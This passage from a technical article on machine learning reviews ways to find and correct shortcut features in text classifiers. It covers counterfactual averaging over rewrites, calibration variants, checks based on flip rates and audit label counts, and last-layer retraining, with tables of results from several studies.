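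The method may also carry the shortcut's influence into the rewritten text. Its prompts include information about which group the text belongs to, and when that information is missing, the model predicts it. In Matton and colleagues' experiments, this information was the label the model predicted from the original text, and the shortcut could have influenced that prediction.

One can also delete the shortcut and classify a single neutral version of the input. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had Llama 2 70B rewrite questions without the user's opinion before answering them. Accuracy on factual questions rose from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model achieved on questions that had never contained an opinion. They warn that the model may delete important information, and they describe a variant that keeps the original text next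 to the rewrite. This variant preserves the content, but the opinion can still affect the answer.

In CTTA terms, removing the shortcut puts all the weight on one version, so in theory the ranking is as good as with equal weights. For the models trained only on labels, removing gender gave an AUROC of 0.942 on occupation and removing the opinion gave 0.662 on maths, both close to the results with equal weights. But ECE on maths was 0.369, compared with 0.155 with equal weights. Fine-tuning included no solutions without an opinion sentence, which may partly explain the higher ECE.

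A version that looks neutral to a person can also be a strong cue for the model. "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct" followed 47.5% of the correct solutions in training and 2.5% of the incorrect ones, so it was as strong a sign of a correct solution as "I think this solution is correct". Using only the unsure version gave an ECE of 0.451. Select-CTTA falls back on equal weights rather than a neutral version because the holder may be unable to tell which value is neutral to the model.

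### Why ordinary calibration does not help

Two simpler methods adjust the model's scores without editing the text. Both were designed to correct a language model's general preference for certain answers, which depends on the prompt's wording.

- **Contextual calibration** measures the preference on an input without content. In one example from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being a positive review. The method divides each label's probability by its probability for such inputs.
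- **Batch calibration** measures the preference on real texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, average the log-probability of each label over an unlabelled batch, then subtract that average from the label's log-probability for every text.

With two labels, both methods add the same number to the log-odds of every text. This can move predictions across the threshold but cannot change their order, so AUROC stays the same. A gender shortcut raises the log-odds for women and lowers them for men, so adding the same number to both cannot correct it.

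Matton and colleagues therefore also tested variants that calculate a separate adjustment for each shortcut value. For contextual calibration on occupation, they wrote ten short biographies that said nothing about the person's work and made a male and a female version of each. For maths, they replaced the solution with a note saying it was missing and kept the opinion sentence. The table gives AUROC for the models trained only on labels. In the balanced test set, the shortcut is unrelated to the label.

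| Method | Occupation, reversed | Occupation, balanced | Maths, reversed | Maths, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, or either method in its ordinary form | 0.378 | 0.793 | 0.077 | 0.583 |
| Batch calibration for each shortcut value | 0.613 | 0.927 | 0.430 | 0.657 |
| Contextual calibration for each shortcut value | 0.890 | 0.922 | 0.430 | 0.643 |
| CTTA with equal weights | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.676 | 0.676 |

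Separate batch calibration nearly matched CTTA on the balanced test sets, and it needs no editor, only a record of each text's shortcut value. It did much worse on the reversed sets because it gives every group the same average. In the reversed occupation data, about 95% of the men are paralegals and 95% of the women are attorneys, so the groups should have very different averages. Making the averages equal removes much of the correct signal along with the effect of the shortcut. The holder cannot tell from unlabelled text whether the groups should have equal averages.

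Separate contextual calibration avoids this problem because it estimates the effect of gender from texts that contain no evidence about the job. In the models that had also learned to predict the text, it scored 0.933 on the reversed occupation set, higher than the 0.913 for equal weights. On maths it reached only 0.111 with those models, perhaps because the fine-tuning data contained nothing like a problem without a solution. Inputs without content also cause trouble in tasks with two sentences. Zhou, Wan and colleagues found that a model tends to predict entailment when both the question and the answer are "N/A", because the two match.

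### What carries over to text encoders

Equal weighting needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works in principle with a BERT-style encoder, including one behind a paid interface. The first Select-CTTA test also works if the interface returns probabilities, and it directly measures how strongly the classifier responds to the named shortcut.

A BERT-style classifier returns only label probabilities, so it cannot supply weights based on text probabilities. The holder could calculate them with a separate generative model, but that model would not reflect the classifier's training data. This is a risk because, in models trained only on labels, text probabilities did not reflect the shortcut learned in fine-tuning, and using them as weights lowered AUROC on occupation from 0.945 to 0.814. Equal weights are therefore the sensible choice for an encoder, and the holder should treat the output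 as a ranking, not as probabilities.

Matton and colleagues tested no encoders, and their proofs cover only two labels, whereas MNLI has three. The closest evidence on averaging an encoder's predictions over rewrites comes from *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, by O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024). They had a language model with 7 billion weights rewrite each text four times, then averaged a fixed BERT classifier's predictions over the original and the rewrites. The more successful version included 16 unlabelled training texts in the prompt as examples of the style to imitate. The other version asked only for paraphrases and needed no training data.

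| Task | BERT alone | Paraphrases | Rewrites in the style of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, three unfamiliar datasets | 52.1% | 55.2% | 57.2% |
| Toxicity, three unfamiliar datasets | 53.9% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| News topics, articles rewritten as social media posts | 88.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |

The style-matched rewrites raised accuracy by 4.48 points on average. Inserting or substituting single words that BERT predicted from context slightly lowered accuracy. These results show that averaging can help an encoder on unfamiliar text, but they are weak evidence about shortcuts, since a faithful paraphrase of a comment about Muslims still mentions Muslims. On toxicity, accuracy improved only on harmless comments.

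O'Brien and colleagues also tried to save computation by rewriting only the texts where the classifier was uncertain. This kept most of the gains on sentiment and toxicity and cut the number of rewritten texts by 58% on average. It would work poorly against a strong shortcut, because the classifier is often confident in the errors that the shortcut causes.

The number of versions needed can be a serious obstacle. Each text needs one version per shortcut value, which is manageable for two genders. But CivilComments records mentions of eight identities, and a comment can mention several. Covering every combination would take 256 versions of each comment, so the holder would have to sample some of them or correct for one identity at a time.

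Anyone with a language model good enough to rewrite the inputs might also consider replacing the encoder with it. The model O'Brien and colleagues used for rewriting scored 71.8% when it classified the unfamiliar toxicity data itself, higher than BERT with any of the corrections. On data like BERT's training set, however, BERT scored 88.5% and the language model 76.3%.

### When an edit changes the evidence

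The method works only if the editor leaves label-relevant content unchanged. No editor can do this when the named feature is itself evidence for the label. Suppose someone names "not" as a shortcut in a film-review classifier and creates one version of each review with the word and one without. "The film is good" and "The film is not good" then produce the same two versions, so they get the same averaged prediction, whatever the averaging weights and however good the classifier is.

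Identity terms are usually safer to swap, but not in every context. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the example of "black power", which a swap turns into "white power". The original comment may be harmless and the edited one toxic, in which case averaging the two predictions raises the harmless comment's toxicity score. The paper also mentions that swapping identity terms with several meanings can produce nonsense.

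An editor can also damage the content when the shortcut is irrelevant. For the biography in the first table whose content implies a 0.30 chance of paralegal, averaging with equal weights gives 0.46, so the predicted label is attorney. Suppose that when the editor changes the subject from a man to a woman, it also changes "argues cases" to "helps prepare cases", and the content of the female version now implies 0.80. The classifier's prediction for that version rises from 0.89 to 0.99. The average moves just above 0.50, and the label changes to paralegal because of the stereotype that averaging was meant to remove.

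To guard against such errors, Matton and colleagues told Claude Opus to change only signs of gender, leaving even awkward wording as it was, and allowed it to mark an edit as impossible. Claude Sonnet judged every rewrite, and automatic checks compared its length and gender markers with those expected from the edit. These safeguards catch obvious failures but could miss a small change in how a biography describes someone's duties.

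Rewriting often has milder side effects. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used rewrites to measure how features such as sentiment affect reward models, which score the answers of other language models. GPT-4o almost always corrected typing errors too, whatever feature it was supposed to change, so comparing an original with its rewrite measures the combined effect of the feature and the cleaner spelling. *RATE* therefore rewrites each text twice, for example from positive to negative and back to positive, and compares the two rewrites, since both are free of the typing errors.

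The same trick could help with CTTA, although Reber and colleagues did not test it there. For a biography about a woman, the holder would rewrite the text to be about a man, rewrite the result to be about a woman again, and average over the two rewrites, leaving out the original. Rewriting twice also provides a check that needs no labels. If the classifier's predictions for the original and the second rewrite differ a lot, the editor has changed something besides gender. But the editor's side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions. This is plausible for corrected spelling but false for an editor that gives women more junior duties than men, which would be the most harmful error in the occupation task.

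## Checking the correction, and what a few labels add

A correction can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut and still make the model worse. Before replacing the original model, the holder should compare it with the corrected one on the same deployment texts. Only the last step below needs correct labels.

1. Fix the correction's settings, and use texts that played no part in choosing them.
2. Change the suspected shortcut in each text, for example by swapping one identity term for another. Record how often each model's prediction changes (its flip rate) and how far its log-odds move.
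3. Make harmless edits of the same kind, such as swapping one weekday for another, to see how much any edit moves the models.
4. Change the real evidence, for example "good" to "bad", and check that the predictions change in the right direction.
5. Repeat step 2 for every other suspected shortcut, including ones that the correction did not target.
6. Count the texts on which the two models disagree, and read some of them.
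7. Label a sample and compare the models' accuracy in each group.

### What a low flip rate can hide

A classifier that calls every film review positive has a flip rate of zero, because no edit can change its prediction. If half the reviews are negative, it is still wrong half the time. The table compares it with three other hypothetical classifiers on reviews evenly split between positive and negative.

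| Classifier | Predictions that change when the actor's name is swapped | Predictions that change when the sentiment is reversed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "positive" | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always right | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows the actor's name | 100% | 0% | Depends on the names |

Step 4 detects the constant classifier, but it detects the always-wrong classifier only if the holder checks the direction of the change. Both steps test only the shortcuts and evidence that someone thought to edit. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same criticism of tests against known shortcuts, which mainly confirm that a model avoids those shortcuts, not that it uses relevant features.

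Flip rates can also miss a shortcut that the model uses. Suppose the evidence adds 1 to a classifier's score and two shortcuts add 0.8 each, for a total of 2.6. Reversing one shortcut lowers the score to 1.0, which leaves the prediction the same, while reversing both lowers it to −0.6 and changes the prediction. Testing the shortcuts one at a time therefore gives a flip rate of zero for each, although the score moves by 1.6 each time.

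Alavi found this in an image classifier trained with eight shortcuts. In three of five runs, a test based on flips found none of them, while a test based on the change in score found all eight. The choice of harmless edits in step 3 also matters. When Alavi used small changes, such as colour shifts, for comparison, the test also confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. When placebos of that kind were the comparison, it confirmed none.

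### Why good calibration is not enough

A shortcut can help keep a model well calibrated as long as the shortcut works. In the earlier example of attorneys and paralegals, the biased probability of 0.98 was exactly right for the training data.

Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, fine-tuned five language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight classification datasets. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if its most influential tokens were among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. Models with lower calibration error tended to make more of these shortcut predictions. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, BERT had the lowest calibration error of the five (0.11) and the largest share of shortcut predictions (66.7%). BART's figures were 0.22 and 54.0%.

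The pattern did not hold on TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, where BERT had both the worst calibration and the most predictions of this kind. The measure also counts valid evidence, such as "awesome" in a positive review. The results therefore show that low calibration error can coexist with heavy use of simple cues, but not that better calibration causes more reliance on shortcuts. Measuring calibration also takes labels, and anyone who has them could use them to compare accuracy by group instead.

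### Over-correction

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) found that regularisation, which adds a penalty during training to keep a model's weights small, can suppress relevant features along with shortcuts (*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*).

A smaller shortcut weight does not by itself show that the correction worked. In a linear regression with uncorrelated features of equal variance, for example, a penalty of strength λ on squared weights multiplies every weight by 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, a shortcut weight of 2 falls to 1 and an evidence weight of 1 falls to 0.5, so the shortcut weight is still twice the evidence weight.

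Hong and colleagues tested four penalties, most of which exempted features already known to be relevant. In artificial data, all four worked when the shortcut was correlated only with those features. When it was also correlated with relevant features that nobody had listed, three of the penalties increased the model's dependence on the shortcut. The fourth worked because it included the information that the shortcut had almost no effect on the label.

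They then used features from BERT to distinguish entailment from contradiction in MNLI. Every contradiction in the training data contained a negation word, but in the test data the entailments contained the negation words instead. Penalties stronger than 0.01 reduced the weight on the shortcut but also made predictions worse.

These penalties act during training, but removing a direction or training an adapter after deployment can do similar damage. Suppose a correction cuts the flip rate for an actor's name from 30% to 5%, but the number of correct responses to 100 edits that reverse a review's sentiment falls from 80 to 60. The correction has probably removed valid evidence, and the holder should try a weaker one or keep the original model.

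### When a second shortcut causes new errors

Correcting one shortcut can increase the errors caused by another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* tested this on UrbanCars, where the background and a nearby object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. The table shows how much lower accuracy is than on data like the training set when the background, the object or both don't match the type of car.

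| Method | Shortcut labels used | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None in training | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

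Correcting one shortcut increased the accuracy drop caused by the other in every case, though the increase was much smaller with last-layer retraining. The drop when both cues were misleading shrank each time, so worst-group accuracy would have improved while accuracy in one of the other groups got worse.

In Alavi's linear model, described earlier, this can happen even if the model gives the second shortcut no more weight than before, because the first shortcut had been outweighing it. Suppose the evidence adds 2 to the score for the correct label, the background (the first shortcut) adds or subtracts 3, and the object (the second) adds or subtracts 2.5. When only the object misleads, the score is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the prediction is correct. Removing the background's influence lowers the score to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the prediction is wrong.

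The same could happen in natural language inference. "The shop did not open on Monday or Tuesday" entails "The shop did not open on Monday". A model might get this right because the shared words push it toward entailment more strongly than "not" pushes it toward contradiction. Correcting only for word overlap could then produce an error. Step 5 shows whether the model relies more on negation after the correction. If negation affects its log-odds as much as before, the correction has probably only removed a cue that was offsetting the effect of negation.

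Alavi confirmed the effect on bird photos where the background and a watermark were both shortcuts. Training on images with varied backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Varying both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Alavi's only text experiment trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Using all 12 kinds of rewrite gave 64.7% accuracy, choosing among them automatically gave at most 62.8%, and ordinary training gave 59.0%. Covering many possible shortcuts may therefore be better than trying to find the right one, at least when every rewrite preserves the label.

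Text adds a further difficulty because one token can carry several shortcuts. A first name, for example, may suggest both gender and religion. *MiMu* (2025), which reduces several shortcuts during training, gives this as a possible reason for some of its weaker results and says that the effects of interacting shortcuts are still unknown.

### Checking the edits themselves

A faulty edit can make a good model look bad in these checks. It does more harm in training, because the model learns from a wrong label. In the bird experiment, Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the edited images but kept the old label. When the edits varied only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

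Checking a few dozen edits may not be enough to rule this out. If all of 50 randomly chosen edits are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The tolerable rate in this experiment was only 3% under Alavi's theory, after allowing for one class being rarer than the other. Showing that the rate is below 3% would require checking 99 random edits and finding no mistakes, since 0.97⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

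### Labels hidden in the choice of settings

A method that runs without labels may still need them to choose its settings. Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* that many earlier methods were tuned on labelled data with the same shift as the test data. Such data already provides much of the information the method is supposed to do without.

A setting can determine which shortcut a method corrects. When the first model in Just Train Twice trained for one pass through the UrbanCars data, the method reduced the drop in accuracy from misleading backgrounds to 8.1 points, but the drop from misleading objects rose to 13.3. With two passes, the drop was 23.3 points for backgrounds and 5.3 for objects. The network had learned to use the background first and the object later. The holder would need labels that cover both shortcuts to choose well between these settings.

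Honda and colleagues reran several methods on BERT, using only data like the training set for any tuning and for deciding when to stop training. Their own method trains several final layers, called experts, that are meant to rely on different features. To make a prediction, it either averages the experts' probabilities or applies a cautious rule. The cautious rule takes the lowest probability any expert gives each label, then picks the label for which this value is highest. If three experts give "entailment" 95%, 90% and 2%, the average is 62%, so averaging predicts entailment. The lowest probability is 2% for entailment and 5% for non-entailment, so the cautious rule predicts non-entailment.

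The table shows accuracy on HANS, PAWS and FEVER Symmetric, three test sets where shortcuts learned in training fail. PAWS tests whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, and FEVER Symmetric tests fact-checking.

| Method | HANS | PAWS | FEVER Symmetric, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 55.2% | 36.7% | 58.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 57.3% | 36.0% | 53.0% |
| EIIL | 61.5% | 31.0% | 56.2% |
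| Several experts, averaged | 63.6% | 47.0% | 62.2% |
| Several experts, cautious rule | 67.2% | 55.7% | 61.8% |

Just Train Twice and EIIL beat ordinary BERT only on HANS. Even this rerun may contain some hidden supervision, because Honda and colleagues kept most settings from the original papers or code. The cautious rule also lowered accuracy on data like the training set, from 84.4% to 81.0% on MNLI and from 91.5% to 83.8% on the duplicate-question task. The method needs labelled training data, so someone who has only a finished model can't use it.

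Among the more recent methods described earlier, TACT, spectral truncation and Sakib and colleagues' corrections also used labels to choose their settings, while Select-CTTA sets its averaging weights using only unlabelled text. Evaluations can also rely on labels in ways that are easy to miss. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* used worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data to decide when to stop training on UrbanCars, even for methods that used no shortcut labels in training.

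Choosing settings and measuring the result on the same small sample also makes the result look too good. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 70%. On 81 labelled texts, the best would score about 79% or 80% by chance if their errors were independent. Real settings would share some errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller. Fixing the settings in advance, or choosing them on one labelled sample and testing on another, avoids this problem.

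### What an audit costs

The calculations in this part are standard statistics applied to invented cases, not results from the studies. To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, the number of labels needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d².

For an accuracy of 70% and a margin of 10 points, this is 3.84 × 0.21/0.01, or about 81 labels. If the group makes up 5% of traffic, the holder would have to label about 1,620 randomly chosen texts to get 81 from the group on average. A margin of 5 points would take about 323 labels from the group, or about 6,460 randomly chosen texts overall.

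Searching for the suspected shortcut reduces the number of labels needed. If the group is all texts with a negation word, a program can find them and 81 labels are enough. If it is neutral pairs with a negation word, the program can't identify which pairs are neutral. Suppose 12% of texts contain a negation word and 5% are neutral pairs with one. About 42% of the search results then belong to the group, so the holder needs to label about 195 of them to get 81 from the group.

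Using a search to choose which texts to label introduces two kinds of bias. First, the search misses texts that express the shortcut in an unexpected way, such as with a misspelled identity term. If it finds 80% of a group, and the model is 70% accurate on those texts but only 50% accurate on the 20% it misses, the audit reports 70% accuracy instead of the true 66%. Labelling a small random sample of the texts that the search rejected helps reveal this error.

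The selected texts also make up too much of the overall sample. Suppose the holder labels 200 texts with a negation word and 200 without, and finds accuracies of 70% and 90%. The plain average is 80%, but weighting the groups by their real shares of 12% and 88% gives 87.6%.

Finding out which of two models is better overall takes fewer labels if you label only the texts on which they disagree. With two possible labels, exactly one model is right on each of these texts. Suppose the models disagree on 8% of traffic, and the corrected model is right on 65 of 100 randomly chosen disagreements. Its overall accuracy is then higher by about 8% × (0.65 − 0.35), or 2.4 points, with a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 3.9. This comparison doesn't measure either model's accuracy within a group. Telling two explanations apart can take even fewer labels, as in the earlier example where one label shifted the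 odds by a factor of 81.

A small audit can also be combined with the flip rate. Alavi's bound says that, leaving out sampling error, a model's error after the shift is at most

e + F/(1 − δ),

where e is its error on labelled texts from before the shift, F is its flip rate on accepted edits, and δ is the share of accepted edits that are faulty. For the constant classifier, F is zero and the bound is its 50% error, so the bound is not misled by its perfect flip rate.

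If e is 10%, F is 5% and δ is 6%, the bound is 15.3%. Allowing for sampling error with 500 labelled texts and 500 edits raises it to about 28%. The bound covers only shifts that single valid edits can produce, and it assumes that the check on the edits does not favour some texts over others.

### Retraining the final layer

A holder who has the model's weights can also use the same labels to retrain the last layer. Alavi's version uses a penalty that pushes many of the layer's weights to zero, and it averages the weights from 20 fits to balanced subsets of the data. These precautions matter because the last layer of a two-class BERT classifier has about 1,500 parameters, far more than the number of labels in a typical audit.

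Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, developed a version that needs correct labels but no shortcut labels. It works as follows:

1. Within each class, sort labelled texts that the model has not seen into a half with high error and a half with low error. Keep the most confident predictions from each half.
2. Look for a small set of directions in the encoder's vectors that leads the final layer to the same prediction for texts from different classes. Features that do this are likely to be shortcuts, since they don't depend on the correct class.
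3. Retrain the final layer to predict well from the full vectors and badly from the part that lies along those directions.

The retraining minimises λ × L_full/L_shortcut, where λ is a constant, L_full is the error on the full vectors and L_shortcut is the error on the shortcut part alone. The table gives the results for BERT, averaged over three runs. Last-layer retraining also used only correct labels here, although it normally needs shortcut labels as well.

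| Method | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 82.2% | 58.5% | 92.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 72.6% | 81.8% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| ShortcutProbe | 74.3% | 82.6% | 79.9% | 88.5% |

Both methods helped the worst group considerably. ShortcutProbe's advantage on MNLI is small compared with the variation between runs. Part of its benefit may depend little on finding the right directions, since Zheng and colleagues found that even random directions helped on chest X-rays.

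These results required far more than a few labels. The methods used up to half of each validation set, which is tens of thousands of texts, for retraining. They used the other half to choose settings by accuracy in the worst class, which needs no shortcut labels. With a few hundred labels, the gains could be much smaller, since last-layer retraining did badly with small samples in the skin-tumour experiment described earlier.

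A holder with 300 labels could use 200 for retraining and 100 for testing. At an accuracy of 70%, the test would have a margin of error of about 9 points, even if all 100 texts came from the same group.

Retraining the final layer can't add information that the encoder never learned to represent. In one of Alavi's experiments, which used an encoder trained from scratch on images with four shortcuts, retraining the final layer reached 19.0% accuracy in the worst group, while retraining the whole network reached 71.3%. With a pretrained encoder and the bird photos, the final layer reached 95.7% and the whole network 98.2%. Poor results from a new final layer trained with enough labels therefore suggest that the holder needs a different encoder.

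### Choosing what to do

The holder can have the system abstain on some texts and pass them to a person. A prediction that changes when the named shortcut is swapped is a better reason to abstain than low confidence, just as it is a better reason to update a model. If predictions change for 4% of 10,000 daily comments, people have to review 400 a day. The system would still miss errors where both versions of a text get the same wrong label.

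| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Use the corrected model | It is right more often where the models disagree, it still responds correctly to changes in the evidence, and no labelled group has become unacceptably worse |
| Abstain on some inputs | A program can find most of the risky texts, and people have time to review them |
| Collect labels and keep the original for now | The unlabelled checks look good, but nobody knows whether the suspected shortcut still predicts the label, or an important group has too few labels |
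| Replace the model | Corrections keep removing valid evidence or causing errors in other groups, and a new final layer trained on enough labels does not help |
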